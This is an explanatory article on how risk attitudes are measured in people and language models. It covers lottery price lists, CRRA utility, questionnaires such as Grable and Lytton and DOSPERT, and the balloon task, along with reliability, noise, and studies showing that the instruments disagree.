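# Do lotteries and questionnaires show how language models take risks in real decisions?

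## What a risk profile is and how it is measured

A risk profile is a summary of how a person or machine trades a higher expected payoff against a safer one. Economists and psychologists have measured people's risk profiles for decades, using lists of gambles, questionnaires and small computer games, and financial advisers use some of the same tools before they invest a client's money. More recently, researchers have given these tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and used the answers to describe the models as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

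Suppose a firm wants a model to manage part of a pension fund, or a hospital wants one to rank patients for treatment, and the supplier describes the model as "risk-neutral". The buyer needs to know how this was measured. The model may have chosen the safe option in four of ten choices, calculated expected values in a game played for tokens, or scored about as high on a questionnaire as the average visitor to a personal-finance website. A model can be classed as risk-neutral on one of these tests but not on another because the tests turn answers into scores in different ways.

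### From a gamble to a number

Most of the tests use stylised lotteries, which are choices between options whose payoffs and probabilities the tester states in full, with no other context. For example, one option might be a gamble that pays 20 tokens with probability 50% and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is the average payoff over many plays, calculated by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results, so 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens.

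A risk-neutral chooser considers only that average, and so values the gamble the same as 10 tokens for certain. A risk-averse chooser would trade the gamble for less than 10 certain tokens, while a risk-seeking one would want more than 10. In the hospital, a risk-neutral chooser would consider saving ten patients for certain exactly as good as an even chance of saving twenty or none.

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the gamble. If it is 7.5 tokens, the chooser gives up 2.5 tokens of expected value to avoid the risk. This difference is called the risk premium, and researchers usually state it as a share of the expected value, here (10 − 7.5) / 10 = 25%. A positive premium means risk aversion. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, subtracts in the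 other order, so its negative percentages mean risk aversion.

These percentages also depend on how far apart the outcomes are. The premium could in principle reach 100% for a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing, but it cannot exceed 50% for one that pays 15 or 5, because nobody has reason to accept less than the guaranteed 5 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore scale the premium by the spread of the gamble to compare results across tasks.

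To compare gambles with different odds, economists go a step further and fit a utility function, a formula for how much a payoff is worth to the chooser. The commonest has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

u(x) = x^(1−g) / (1−g), with u(x) = ln x when g = 1.

The chooser takes whichever option has the higher expected utility. The CRRA coefficient, g, sets the shape of the utility curve. At g = 0 the curve is a straight line and the chooser is risk-neutral. When g is positive, the curve flattens as payoffs grow, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, and the chooser is risk-averse. When g is negative, the curve steepens as payoffs grow and the chooser is risk-seeking. At g = 1 the utility function is a logarithm, because the main formula would divide by zero.

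In the token example, indifference between 7.5 sure tokens and the gamble means that 7.5^(1−g) = 0.5 × 20^(1−g), so g is about 0.29. A chooser with g = 0.5, whose utility is the square root of the payoff, would have a certainty equivalent of 5 tokens and a premium of 50%. When g is 1 or more, the formula gives odd results, because the utility of zero is minus infinity and the chooser would not pay anything for a gamble that might return zero.

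"Constant relative" means that multiplying every payoff by the same factor doesn't change the choice, because the factor cancels out of the comparison. The choice is the same for ten dollars as for ten million. The formula assumes this, but people playing for real money have made choices that violate it.

### Price lists and ladders of sure amounts

The best-known list of gambles comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Participants see ten rows and pick Option A or Option B in each. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60; Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher payoff is 10% in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points per row, reaching 100% in the last. Participants do not see the expected values, but they know that the experimenters will draw one row at random and play it for money.

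In the top row, Option A is worth $1.17 more than Option B on average. Its lead shrinks to $0.16 in row four, and in row five Option B is worth $0.18 more. A risk-neutral chooser therefore takes the safe option, A, four times and then switches to B. The two options are equally attractive at g = 0.41 in row six and at g = 0.68 in row seven, so someone who switches after six safe choices has a coefficient between those values. A minority of participants switch back and forth, which is why Holt and Laury score the total number of safe choices instead of the row where a participant first switches.

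| Safe choices | CRRA coefficient | Holt and Laury's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | highly risk loving |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | very risk loving |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | risk loving |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | risk neutral |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | slightly risk averse |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | risk averse |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | very risk averse |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | highly risk averse |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | stay in bed |

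"Risk neutral" thus covers a range of risk attitudes. A chooser at the upper edge of that range would still be labeled risk neutral, even though it would sell the 20-token gamble for about 8.85 tokens, a risk premium of more than 11%.

A certainty-equivalent ladder instead keeps the gamble fixed and raises the sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues, who adapted their method from Holt and Laury and similar experiments, tell a model that it is playing a choice game. The model must name one of two options: a 50% chance of 20 tokens, or a sure amount that rises from 5 to 15 tokens in eleven rungs. Because a language model draws its words partly at random, one answer is weak evidence, so the researchers present each rung 50 times, for 550 choices in all. They can show the rungs together in one prompt or each in a fresh conversation. The certainty equivalent lies where the model switches from the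 gamble to the sure amount.

The spacing of the rungs limits what such a ladder can detect. If a model gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens but takes the sure amount when it is 10, its switching point is somewhere in between and is estimated at about 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues count this as perfect risk neutrality, although taken literally it is a premium of 5%. A single switching point also doesn't describe the whole set of answers. One model may switch from always gambling to never gambling across a single rung, while another with the same certainty equivalent takes the safe option a little more often at each step. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore include three things in a profile: the average level of risk aversion, how much it varies between domains, and how sharp the switch is.

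In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) generate pairs of lotteries with random numbers, instead of using an ordered list, and ask the model which it prefers. In one pair, Option A is an even chance of $100 or $200, and Option B is a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. They fit a utility function to the choices, assuming that the probability of a risky choice rises smoothly with the gap in expected utility between the options. This allows for some noise in the choices.

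Fitting a utility function to a model's choices always produces a risk coefficient, even when no utility function describes those choices. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier work for often failing to check whether one does. In their own tests, the best-fitting function predicted about 94% of one model's new choices but only 60% of another's, and random guessing would get 50% right. A risk coefficient for the second model would therefore mean very little.

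### Questionnaires written for people

Financial planners have long preferred questionnaires, and the one that researchers have used with language models is the 13-item scale in *Financial risk tolerance revisited* (Grable and Lytton, 1999). In one item, respondents imagine they are on a television game show and choose between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance at $5,000, a 25% chance at $10,000 and a 5% chance at $100,000. These answers earn 1, 2, 3 and 4 points respectively. Respondents never see the points. Their score is the sum over all items, and a higher score means greater tolerance of risk. Other items that Grable and Lytton tested don't involve odds. For example, respondents say how their best friend would describe them as a risk taker, or what they would do about a long-planned holiday if they lost their job three weeks before it.

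Total scores on the Grable and Lytton scale can range from 13 to 47. *The Grable and Lytton risk-tolerance scale* (Kuzniak, Rabbani and colleagues, 2015) reports a mean of 27.53 across 160,279 responses collected on a public website.

Wang and colleagues give the scale to a model as multiple-choice questions, with the points hidden, and average the total over 20 runs. They use a plain prompt, one that encourages boldness and one that encourages caution, and word each in five ways to limit the effect of any one phrasing. Under the plain prompt, their six models scored between about 23 and 28, a range labelled "average" on the scale. Wang and colleagues describe these models as risk-neutral.

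This use of "risk-neutral" differs from Holt and Laury's. The four game-show options have expected values of $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000. A chooser who followed expected value would take the 5% chance at $100,000 and score the maximum of 4 points, so a strictly risk-neutral model looks bold on this item. An "average" total places a model near the middle of a human population that is mostly risk-averse on Holt and Laury's list. A buyer who reads "risk-neutral" in a supplier's document would have to ask which meaning applies.

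The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, drops the idea of one total. In the revised version by Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, respondents rate 30 activities from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely") according to how likely they would be to engage in them. The activities fall into five domains, with one example of each here:

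- ethical: having an affair with a married person
- financial: investing 10% of your annual income in a new business venture
- health and safety: engaging in unprotected sex
- social: disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue
- recreational: taking a weekend sky-diving class

Adding the ratings within each domain gives five separate scores. On a companion scale, people rate how risky each activity seems. Blais and Weber want both ratings because the likelihood rating alone doesn't show why two people differ. One person may be less likely to go sky-diving than another because only the first thinks it dangerous, or because both do but only the first minds the danger.

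A model answers each item with a number from 1 to 7. The questionnaire is easy to administer, but the answers are hard to interpret because some items assume things a language model doesn't have, such as an annual income or a weekend. If a model gives sky-diving a 2, that rating might describe a typical person, a cautious assistant or nothing in particular. Wang and colleagues use DOSPERT to check whether a model they trained to take more or less risk in lotteries also changes its answers elsewhere.

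### The balloon task

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task, or BART, replaces stated odds with a game in which the player pumps up a balloon on a screen. Each pump adds money to a temporary bank. The player can stop at any time and keep that money, but loses it if the balloon bursts first. In the original version, according to UBC Sauder's *Balloon Analog Risk Task (BART)*, each pump earned 5 cents and players went through 90 balloons in three colours. Players were not told that the colours had different chances of bursting.

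*Harshness and unpredictability during childhood*, which used a 30-balloon version, describes how the computer decides when a balloon bursts. With each pump, the computer draws a number from 1 to 128 without putting it back, and the balloon bursts when it draws the 1. The chance of a burst is therefore 1/128 on the first pump, 1/127 on the second, and so on up to certainty on the 128th. Before the first pump, the balloon is equally likely to burst at any of the 128 pumps. A player who plans k pumps keeps the money with probability (128 − k)/128 and earns 5k(128 − k)/128 cents on average. Average earnings peak at $1.60, when the player plans 64 pumps.

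*Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults* notes that young adults typically stop at about half that number. Stopping at 32 would fit a CRRA coefficient of about 0.67, near the top of Holt and Laury's "risk averse" band, if they knew the odds, but they don't. Someone who stops early may dislike risk or may expect the balloons to burst sooner than they do. The usual score, the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst, does not distinguish between these explanations.

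*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses a version of the balloon task for language models. The prompt gives the reward per pump, states that the balloon bursts at an unknown point, and asks how many pumps the model would make. The model commits to a number in advance, whereas a person learns about the balloons by watching them burst and feels the stake grow with every pump. The preprint also uses the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over at the risk of hitting a loss card. The player knows how many loss cards there are, so the score depends less on guesses about the odds.

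### Reliability and validity

An instrument, meaning any fixed procedure for eliciting a risk profile, is reliable if it gives steady results. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same test. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions that differ only in ways that should not matter, such as "a 50% chance of 20 tokens" and "5 in 10 times you receive 20 tokens". Psychologists also check questionnaires for internal consistency, meaning whether people who give a bold answer to one item tend to give bold answers to the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. Kuzniak and colleagues put it at 0.77 for the Grable and Lytton scale, which is ordinary for a psychological questionnaire.

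Language models are easy to retest. Mikaelson and colleagues report how much the certainty equivalent varies over repeated runs and, separately, how much it changes when they reword the prompt, reverse the order of the options or change the answer format. A model is stable if its certainty equivalent changes little under these conditions. Consistency is a stronger property. A model is consistent if it shows the same risk attitude when the stakes, the domain, the beneficiary or the type of task changes. Instability is a problem for everyone, but inconsistency may be appropriate, since few people would want a model to have the same risk attitude in a token game and in an intensive care unit. When a model's risk attitude varies in this way, a score from one setting does not carry over to another.

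A reliable instrument may still not measure what it is meant to measure. Grable and Lytton first checked face validity by reading more than 100 candidate questions and discarding those that were plainly about something else, such as tolerance for physical pain. Convergent validity is agreement between different instruments meant to measure the same thing. Kuzniak and colleagues report that Grable and Lytton compared their scale with a single question from a large American household survey, on how much financial risk the respondent is willing to take, and found a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

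Predictive validity, or how well a measurement forecasts behaviour outside the test, matters most for the pension fund and the hospital. Kuzniak and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between a person's score and the share of savings held in equities, which means the score explains about 7% of the variation in that share between people. This is not strictly a forecast, because respondents reported their holdings around the time they took the test. For the balloon task, Lejuez, Read and colleagues (2002) found in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* that scores were correlated with self-reported risks in addiction, health and safety, beyond what demographics and questionnaires could explain.

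These figures were measured in people and do not transfer to a language model that takes the same test. A person's questionnaire score is linked to the shares in their portfolio because the same temperament shaped both. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether a model's lottery answers are similarly linked to its later behavior, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees such a link.

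### The model's own attitude and the user's

Researchers use these tests to look for two different things in models, and the wording of a prompt often doesn't make clear which. Some look for a disposition of the model itself, meaning a tendency that comes from training and appears regardless of who the user is. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), for example, describes models as having stable "personalities" in risk-taking that differ between models.

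Other researchers study the risk attitude a model adopts on someone else's behalf. Wang and colleagues propose to survey the person or company that will use the model, turn the answers into a target utility function, and train the model until its choices match it. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models simulate human survey respondents and used the CRRA formula to compare the simulated choices with the real ones.

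The same ladder of tokens can serve either purpose. Mikaelson and colleagues have the model choose for itself, then for a human whose preferences it has to estimate, then for another AI system. Some models take less risk for the human. A low certainty equivalent in the human version is hard to interpret, because the model may be cautious with other people's tokens, or it may believe that humans dislike risk and would want it to choose accordingly. Most of Holt and Laury's participants did dislike risk.

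A researcher can test whether a model's own disposition toward risk is steady and whether it appears in other settings, but no disposition is the correct one, so a coefficient of 0.3 is no more correct than one of 0.6. An attitude the model adopts for a user can be wrong, because it can be compared with the user's preferences. If a pension fund's members would accept 7.5 tokens in place of the gamble and the model requires 10, the model has misjudged their preferences, even if it requires 10 consistently.

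## What a choice between lotteries can and cannot reveal

Suppose a pension fund learns that its members would trade a 20-token gamble for 7.5 certain tokens. To invest their savings, it also needs to know how they would choose among bets with other odds, other payoffs and far more money. Nobody can ask about all of these, so economists fit a utility function to a few answers and use it to predict the rest. The predictions depend on assumptions about the function's shape, what counts as a payoff, and how much of the answers is noise. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a function that fits the test answers well can still poorly predict the choices members would make about their pensions.

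### The same premium on two gambles

Suppose a chooser demands a 24% risk premium on a 50/50 gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens, so the certainty equivalent is 7.6 tokens. The CRRA coefficient this implies depends on the gamble's two payoffs.

If the gamble pays 0 or 20 tokens, the zero adds nothing to expected utility, and indifference means that

7.6^(1−g) = 0.5 × 20^(1−g).

Dividing both sides by 20^(1−g) gives 0.38^(1−g) = 0.5. So 1 − g = ln 0.5 / ln 0.38 = 0.72, and g is 0.28.

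If the gamble pays 5 or 15 tokens, the equation is

7.6^(1−g) = 0.5 × 5^(1−g) + 0.5 × 15^(1−g).

This has no neat solution, but g can be found by trial and error. At g = 1 the certainty equivalent is the square root of 5 × 15, or 8.66 tokens, which is a premium of 13%. At g = 2 it is 7.5 tokens, a premium of 25%. The answer lies between these, at about g = 1.9.

On Holt and Laury's scale, 0.28 is "slightly risk averse" and 1.9 is "stay in bed". The coefficients differ so much because the 5-or-15 gamble has half the spread of the 0-or-20 gamble, so giving up 2.4 tokens to avoid it implies a much more sharply curved utility function. A chooser with a coefficient of 0.28 would give up only about 4% of the expected value to avoid the 5-or-15 gamble, while one with a coefficient of 1.9 would pay nothing for the 0-or-20 gamble. If a model gives up 24% of the expected value to avoid either gamble,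 no single CRRA coefficient describes its choices, and a supplier who reports only the premium has left out the gamble needed to interpret it.

Holt and Laury's list has a related weakness. Only four payoffs appear on it, so the choices depend on utility at only four points. If p is the chance of the higher payoff, an expected-utility maximiser takes the safe option whenever

p × [u(3.85) − u(2.00)] < (1 − p) × [u(1.60) − u(0.10)].

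If someone makes six safe choices and then switches, the step from $2.00 to $3.85 must be worth between 43% and 67% as much to them as the step from $0.10 to $1.60. To a risk-neutral person, it would be worth 123% as much. The list measures only this ratio, and the rest of the utility curve comes from the CRRA formula.

Other curves fit the same answers. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) gives the example of a person who seeks risk when there is a chance of the best prize and avoids it when there is a chance of the worst. It calculates that imposing CRRA raises the share of choices that count as risk-averse from 30% to almost 70%. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently* compared Holt and Laury's list in the laboratory with a method that keeps the odds at 50/50. Both methods classified people the same way as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking, but they ranked people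 quite differently by how risk-averse they were.

### From small stakes to large ones

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin published a theorem about what small gambles imply for large ones. It concerns a person who turns down a 50/50 gamble to win $11 or lose $10. Rabin assumes that this person maximises expected utility, that utility depends on final wealth (everything the person owns once the gamble is over), and that the utility curve never gets steeper as wealth grows. He also assumes that the person would turn down the gamble at every level of wealth. Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, give a shorter proof than his:

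1. The person turns down the gamble, so the next $11 can't be worth more to them than the last $10 they own.
2. The curve flattens as wealth grows, so the last $10 are worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $11. The next $11 are therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $11.
3. This holds at every level of wealth, so each further $11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $11 before it. If the next $11 are worth one unit of utility, all possible gains together are worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.
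4. Losses grow in the same proportion. The first $11 lost costs at least 1.1 units, the second at least 1.21, and eight such steps cost more than 12.5 units.

Eight steps of $11 make $88, so the person must refuse any 50/50 gamble that could lose $88, even if the prize is a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse that gamble, though many people would turn down the $11 one.

The result doesn't require the person to behave this way at every level of wealth. Balter and colleagues also consider someone with $290,000 who would turn down a 50/50 gamble to win $110 or lose $100 at any wealth up to $300,000. That person must also refuse to risk $1,000 for a prize of $2.4 million.

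Most of the replies dispute the assumption about final wealth. Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, points out that the axioms of expected utility theory don't specify what the prizes are. If the prizes are changes in wealth, a person judges a win of $11 without adding it to their savings, and step 3 fails. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, construct a utility function of this kind that produces ordinary caution at both small and large stakes. A person with that function needs a prize of about $149 to risk losing $100, and so turns down $110, but would risk $1,680 for $3,412.

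Rubinstein admits that, under this reply, someone who has $1,000 may refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 and yet, starting from nothing, prefer an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a sure $1,000, although the final outcomes are the same. Anyone who writes a gamble into a prompt has to pick one of these descriptions, and a language model's choices might imply a different coefficient under the other.

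Some replies consider the other risks people face. According to *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020), people's investments and health already expose them to risks much larger than a $10 bet. If they took these risks into account, and never chose an option that was worse at every level of outcome, they could not be averse to small gambles under any theory of choice. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) therefore models people who judge a gamble apart from their other risks. Another reply, *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024), keeps expected utility and final wealth but allows people to have their own beliefs about the odds, and finds that this is enough to avoid the extreme predictions.

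Rabin presented his theorem as an argument against expected utility, and the replies weaken that argument somewhat. But they don't justify inferring how someone treats large stakes from how they treat small ones. If utility depends on changes in wealth, someone's answer about $11 doesn't determine their utility curve at $11 million, so a tester would have to measure it there.

The CRRA formula avoids Rabin's absurd result when researchers enter the payoffs without background wealth, as they usually do in tests of models. But it then predicts that multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor leaves the percentage premium unchanged, so a chooser who demands a 24% premium on a 20-token gamble must also demand 24% on a 20-million-token gamble. If the premium changes with the stakes, the fitted function is wrong and its coefficient can't be used at other stakes.

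People fail this test, becoming sharply more risk-averse when Holt and Laury multiplied real cash payoffs by 20, 50 and 90. Scaling up hypothetical payoffs made little difference, and the tokens in a prompt are hypothetical too. Mikaelson and colleagues vary the size of the payoffs in their benchmark, so models can be given the same test, but a constant premium on hypothetical millions would be weak evidence of how a model would treat real millions.

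Background wealth also affects how risk-averse a chooser appears. Take a chooser with logarithmic utility (g = 1) and $1,000 in savings. A 50/50 gamble for $20 or nothing is worth $9.95 to them, 0.5% below its expected value, and this answer would count as perfectly risk-neutral on Mikaelson and colleagues' ladder. The same gamble for $20,000 is worth about $3,583, 64% below its expected value. We should therefore expect a risk-neutral score on small payoffs even from a chooser who is very cautious about large ones.

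### Noise that looks like caution

So far the choosers have always taken the option they prefer. Real choosers, people and language models alike, are less regular. The usual way to allow for this is the random utility model, which Wang and colleagues use:

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(U_R − U_S))).

U_R and U_S are the expected utilities of the risky and the safe option, and b measures how closely the choices follow the difference between them. At b = 0, the chooser is equally likely to pick either option. When b is very large, the chooser switches abruptly from one option to the other where their expected utilities are equal.

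Someone who tosses a coin for each of the ten rows in Holt and Laury's list will make five safe choices on average, which is classed as "slightly risk averse". That person has a 62% chance of being classed as risk-averse to some degree, a 21% chance of being classed as risk-neutral and a 17% chance of being classed as risk-loving. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) summarises Holt and Laury's own participants as 56–81% risk-averse, 13–29% risk-neutral and 6–15% risk-loving, depending on the condition. A large group choosing by coin toss would produce nearly the same breakdown.

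Most of Holt and Laury's participants switched only once between the safe and risky options, so they were not choosing at random. The usual score, the number of safe choices, doesn't show this. A tester has to look at the pattern of choices, especially in the last row, where the choice is between $2.00 and $3.85 with no risk and someone choosing at random would take the $2.00 half the time.

The direction of the error depends on how the tester builds the list. Mikaelson and colleagues' list runs from 5 to 15 certain tokens, with the gamble's expected value in the middle, so a coin-tosser makes as many safe choices as a risk-neutral chooser. If the list ran from 1 to 11 tokens, the same coin-tosser would appear to value the gamble at about 6 tokens and look strongly risk-averse, while a list from 9 to 19 would make the coin-tosser look risk-seeking. Andersson, Holm and colleagues used this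 effect in an experiment with a large sample of Danes, reported in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*. By changing the bias that random choices introduce, they made risk aversion appear to fall with cognitive ability in one task and rise with it in another.

Estimating b and g together is the standard remedy, but it can go wrong when the stakes change. In *Risk Aversion Reversals*, Sung and Wincelberg (2026) compare two imaginary people, using a version of the model whose noise follows a bell curve. Anne has a CRRA coefficient of 0.8 and Bob 0.3, and Bob's choices are noisier. Offered $8 for certain or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If all the payoffs triple, the model predicts 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob, so Anne now gambles more often than Bob even though she is more risk-averse.

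Neither person's attitude has changed. Tripling the payoffs multiplies every utility difference by 3^(1−g), which is about 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob, while their noise stays the same. Noise therefore obscures Bob's preference for the safe option less than it did before. Sung and Wincelberg prove that CRRA produces such reversals for some gambles no matter how the noise differs between the two people, and they cite experimental evidence against the pattern. They recommend other utility functions without this problem. A buyer who ranks two models by coefficients fitted on small stakes could find the ranking reversed at larger stakes purely because of the formula.

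Noise also makes it harder to compare instruments. Suppose a person slightly prefers $14 for certain to a 50% chance of $30. They might take the $14 in 60% of trials when choosing between the two, but price the gamble below $14 in 90% of trials. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stable preference can produce different percentages in the two tasks. Under the paper's basic assumptions, the percentages only have to be on the same side of 50%.

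They applied this reasoning to 747 past experiments. People had seemed more risk-averse when choosing than when pricing in roughly 70–80% of these, but 80–90% of all the experiments were compatible with stable preferences, partly because the test is weak. When O'Donoghue and colleagues used data that linked each person's choices to that person's prices, and assumed that preferences and noise both follow a bell curve, they rejected stability in about 80% of the 84 groups they examined. The differences ran in both directions. A tester can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times and see directly whether both percentages fall on the same side of 50%, which is rarely practical with a person.

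### Caution about risk and the usefulness of a good

Suppose a hospital has ten patients who each need one dose of a drug, and it must choose between a guaranteed supply and a gamble with equal chances of twenty doses or none. Doses beyond the tenth are useless, so the gamble treats five patients on average, and the hospital should take any guaranteed supply of more than five doses. Measured in doses, its certainty equivalent is 5 and its premium is 50%, even though it is risk-neutral about patients.

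A real aversion to risk can produce the same number. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends risk-weighted expected utility, a theory in which people may care about risk itself and not only about how useful each outcome is. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r(p) is the weight that the chooser gives to it. Take a chooser for whom every token is equally useful but who gives the better outcome a weight of p². An even chance of 20 tokens or nothing is worth 0.25 × 20 = 5 tokens to them. It is also worth 5 tokens to an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the payoff.

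These two choosers both value any chance p of 20 tokens at p² × 20, so changing the odds doesn't help to tell them apart. Their valuations differ when the lower payoff is raised above zero. On a 50/50 gamble between 5 and 15 tokens, the square-root chooser's certainty equivalent is 9.33 tokens and the risk-weighting chooser's is 7.5.

The cause of caution matters when someone applies a result about one good to another, though an economist who accepts expected utility theory may object to separating causes because, in that theory, risk aversion is the curvature of utility. Caution that arises because surplus doses are useless gives no reason to expect caution about lives saved, where the twentieth life is worth as much as the first, but caution about risk itself might well carry over.

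Mikaelson and colleagues have not tried to separate the two, but they argue that risk neutrality is easier to interpret. If a model maximises the expected amount of a good, and there is no reason to think that each extra unit is more useful than the last, this is strong evidence of a neutral attitude to risk. That seems right for tokens, but it would not help the hospital. A model that treated doses like tokens would pass up nine certain doses for the gamble and treat five patients on average instead of nine.

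### What the lotteries leave out

Unlike a pension fund's investments, the gambles in these tests come with stated odds. When the odds aren't stated, a cautious choice may reflect pessimism about them instead of a dislike of risk, as in the balloon task. A risk-neutral manager who believes that the chance of winning 20 tokens is 38% values the gamble at 7.6 tokens, and so does a manager who believes the chance is 50% but requires a 24% risk premium. Researchers therefore can't calculate a risk-aversion coefficient from the choice without separately measuring what the chooser believes. Choosers may also dislike not knowing the odds, which a lottery with stated odds can't measure.

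The most common test gambles have even odds, which makes them a poor guide to choices involving rare disasters. Mikaelson and colleagues use only 50/50 gambles and say that leaving out very unlikely extreme outcomes is a gap that matters for safety. The two coefficients that both fitted a 24% premium can lead to opposite choices when a disaster is unlikely. Suppose the pension fund can have $101 million for certain, or take a risk that leaves it with $102 million in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $1 million in the other. With a coefficient of 0.28, the risk is worth about $101.9 million, so the fund takes it. With a coefficient of 1.9, it is worth about $95.3 million, so the fund refuses. People also tend not to weight small probabilities in proportion to their size, so even a coefficient that is right at even odds could wrongly predict choices about rare disasters.

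Most deployed systems make many decisions in a row, and small risks add up. A manager who accepts a 1% chance of ruin each week faces a 41% chance of ruin within a year. Whether accepting that risk is reckless depends on whether the manager sees 52 separate choices or one policy, and a single lottery can't show whether a chooser adds up the risks. A chooser facing a sequence of decisions can also cut back after a loss, which can make an early risk more acceptable than it would be alone.

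Someone who acts for others may refuse a gamble because of a rule. If a trustee's mandate forbids any investment that could lose more than a tenth of the fund, the trustee will refuse a 50/50 chance of doubling the fund or losing half of it, and would still refuse if the prize were ten times larger. Fitting a utility function to these refusals would suggest extreme risk aversion, but the same trustee might pick the highest expected return among the investments the mandate allows. The fitted risk-aversion coefficient would then give wrong predictions for both allowed and forbidden investments.

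In real decisions, a chooser can often wait, ask or decline. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning 20 tokens or losing 10, worth 5 tokens on average, and a test costing 2 tokens would reveal the outcome beforehand. A risk-neutral chooser buys the test and gambles only if the result is good, which is worth 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 tokens on average. An observer who sees only that the chooser didn't gamble immediately might call this caution. The test is worth buying at any price below 5 tokens, so a model that paid 6 would be too careful, and one that never bought it at 2 would forgo an average of 3 tokens each time. Both models might still give identical answers when asked to choose between two lotteries with no option to buy a test.

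## Studies of people: do lotteries and questionnaires agree, and do they predict behaviour?

Lotteries leave out much of what matters in real decisions, but a lottery score could still be useful if it agreed with other measures of risk attitude and predicted what people do with their money or health. Economists and psychologists have tested for both agreement and prediction in thousands of people, with two kinds of measure. In choice tasks, such as price lists and the balloon task, people make decisions that usually affect their pay, and researchers infer their risk attitude from those decisions. In self-reports, such as DOSPERT, people describe themselves or say how they would behave. Economists have generally preferred choice tasks, because someone with money at stake has a reason to answer truthfully, but most of the evidence favours self-reports.

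### Agreement between instruments

In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 healthy people six choice tasks for real money, including Holt and Laury's list, the balloon task and the Columbia Card Task. They labelled each person risk-averse or risk-seeking in each task by comparing the person's choices with those of someone who maximises expected value. The share labelled risk-seeking was 0% in the balloon task, 24% on Holt and Laury's list and 79% in the card task. Only 13% of participants got the same label in all six tasks, compared with 9% when the researchers shuffled each task's results at random among the participants.

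Two measures might give different results for how cautious people are but still rank them in a similar order. Pedroni and colleagues found only limited agreement in these rankings, with rank correlations between pairs of tasks ranging from 0.06 to 0.34. The highest was between Holt and Laury's list and another set of price lists, a very similar task. Holt and Laury's list and the balloon task correlated at 0.08.

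Neither differences in numeracy nor learning during the balloon task explained the disagreement. Pedroni and colleagues also fitted prospect theory, which allows people to weigh losses differently from gains and to distort probabilities, but the disagreement remained. The typical participant gave losses 1.64 times the weight of gains in the price lists but only 0.43 times in the card task. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their preferences while they answer, using different strategies for different tasks.

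*The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) found similar disagreement among tasks with much the same payoffs. In Innsbruck, 198 students completed a Holt and Laury list, a certainty-equivalent ladder and a menu of six gambles. In a fourth task, they collected boxes for money, knowing that one of the 100 boxes hid a bomb that would wipe out their earnings. A risk-neutral person would have expected to earn about €12 in each task. Rank correlations between the tasks lay between 0.22 and 0.37. The CRRA coefficient for the whole group was 0.39 on the menu, 0.60 on the list, 0.63 in the bomb task and 0.84 on the ladder. On Holt and Laury's scale, the group was "slightly risk averse" on the menu and "very risk averse" on the ladder.

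Holzmeister and Stefan tested whether two tasks give the same coefficient for the same person, which a correlation can't show. They worked out the range of coefficients that could explain each student's choices in each of four tasks, then counted how often these ranges overlapped. The average student's ranges overlapped in 2.8 of the six pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 if students had chosen at random. They also simulated students by drawing the answer for each task independently from the real answers, and the overlaps looked much like those in the real data.

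The students seem to have known that they took more risk in some tasks than in others. They rated their choices as riskier in those tasks, and students with better numeracy were no more stable than the rest. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that the variation should therefore not count as inconsistency. That is a reasonable defence of the students, but not of the instruments. If a person knowingly takes more risk on a menu than on a ladder, a tester who has seen only the menu choices will still mispredict the ladder choices.

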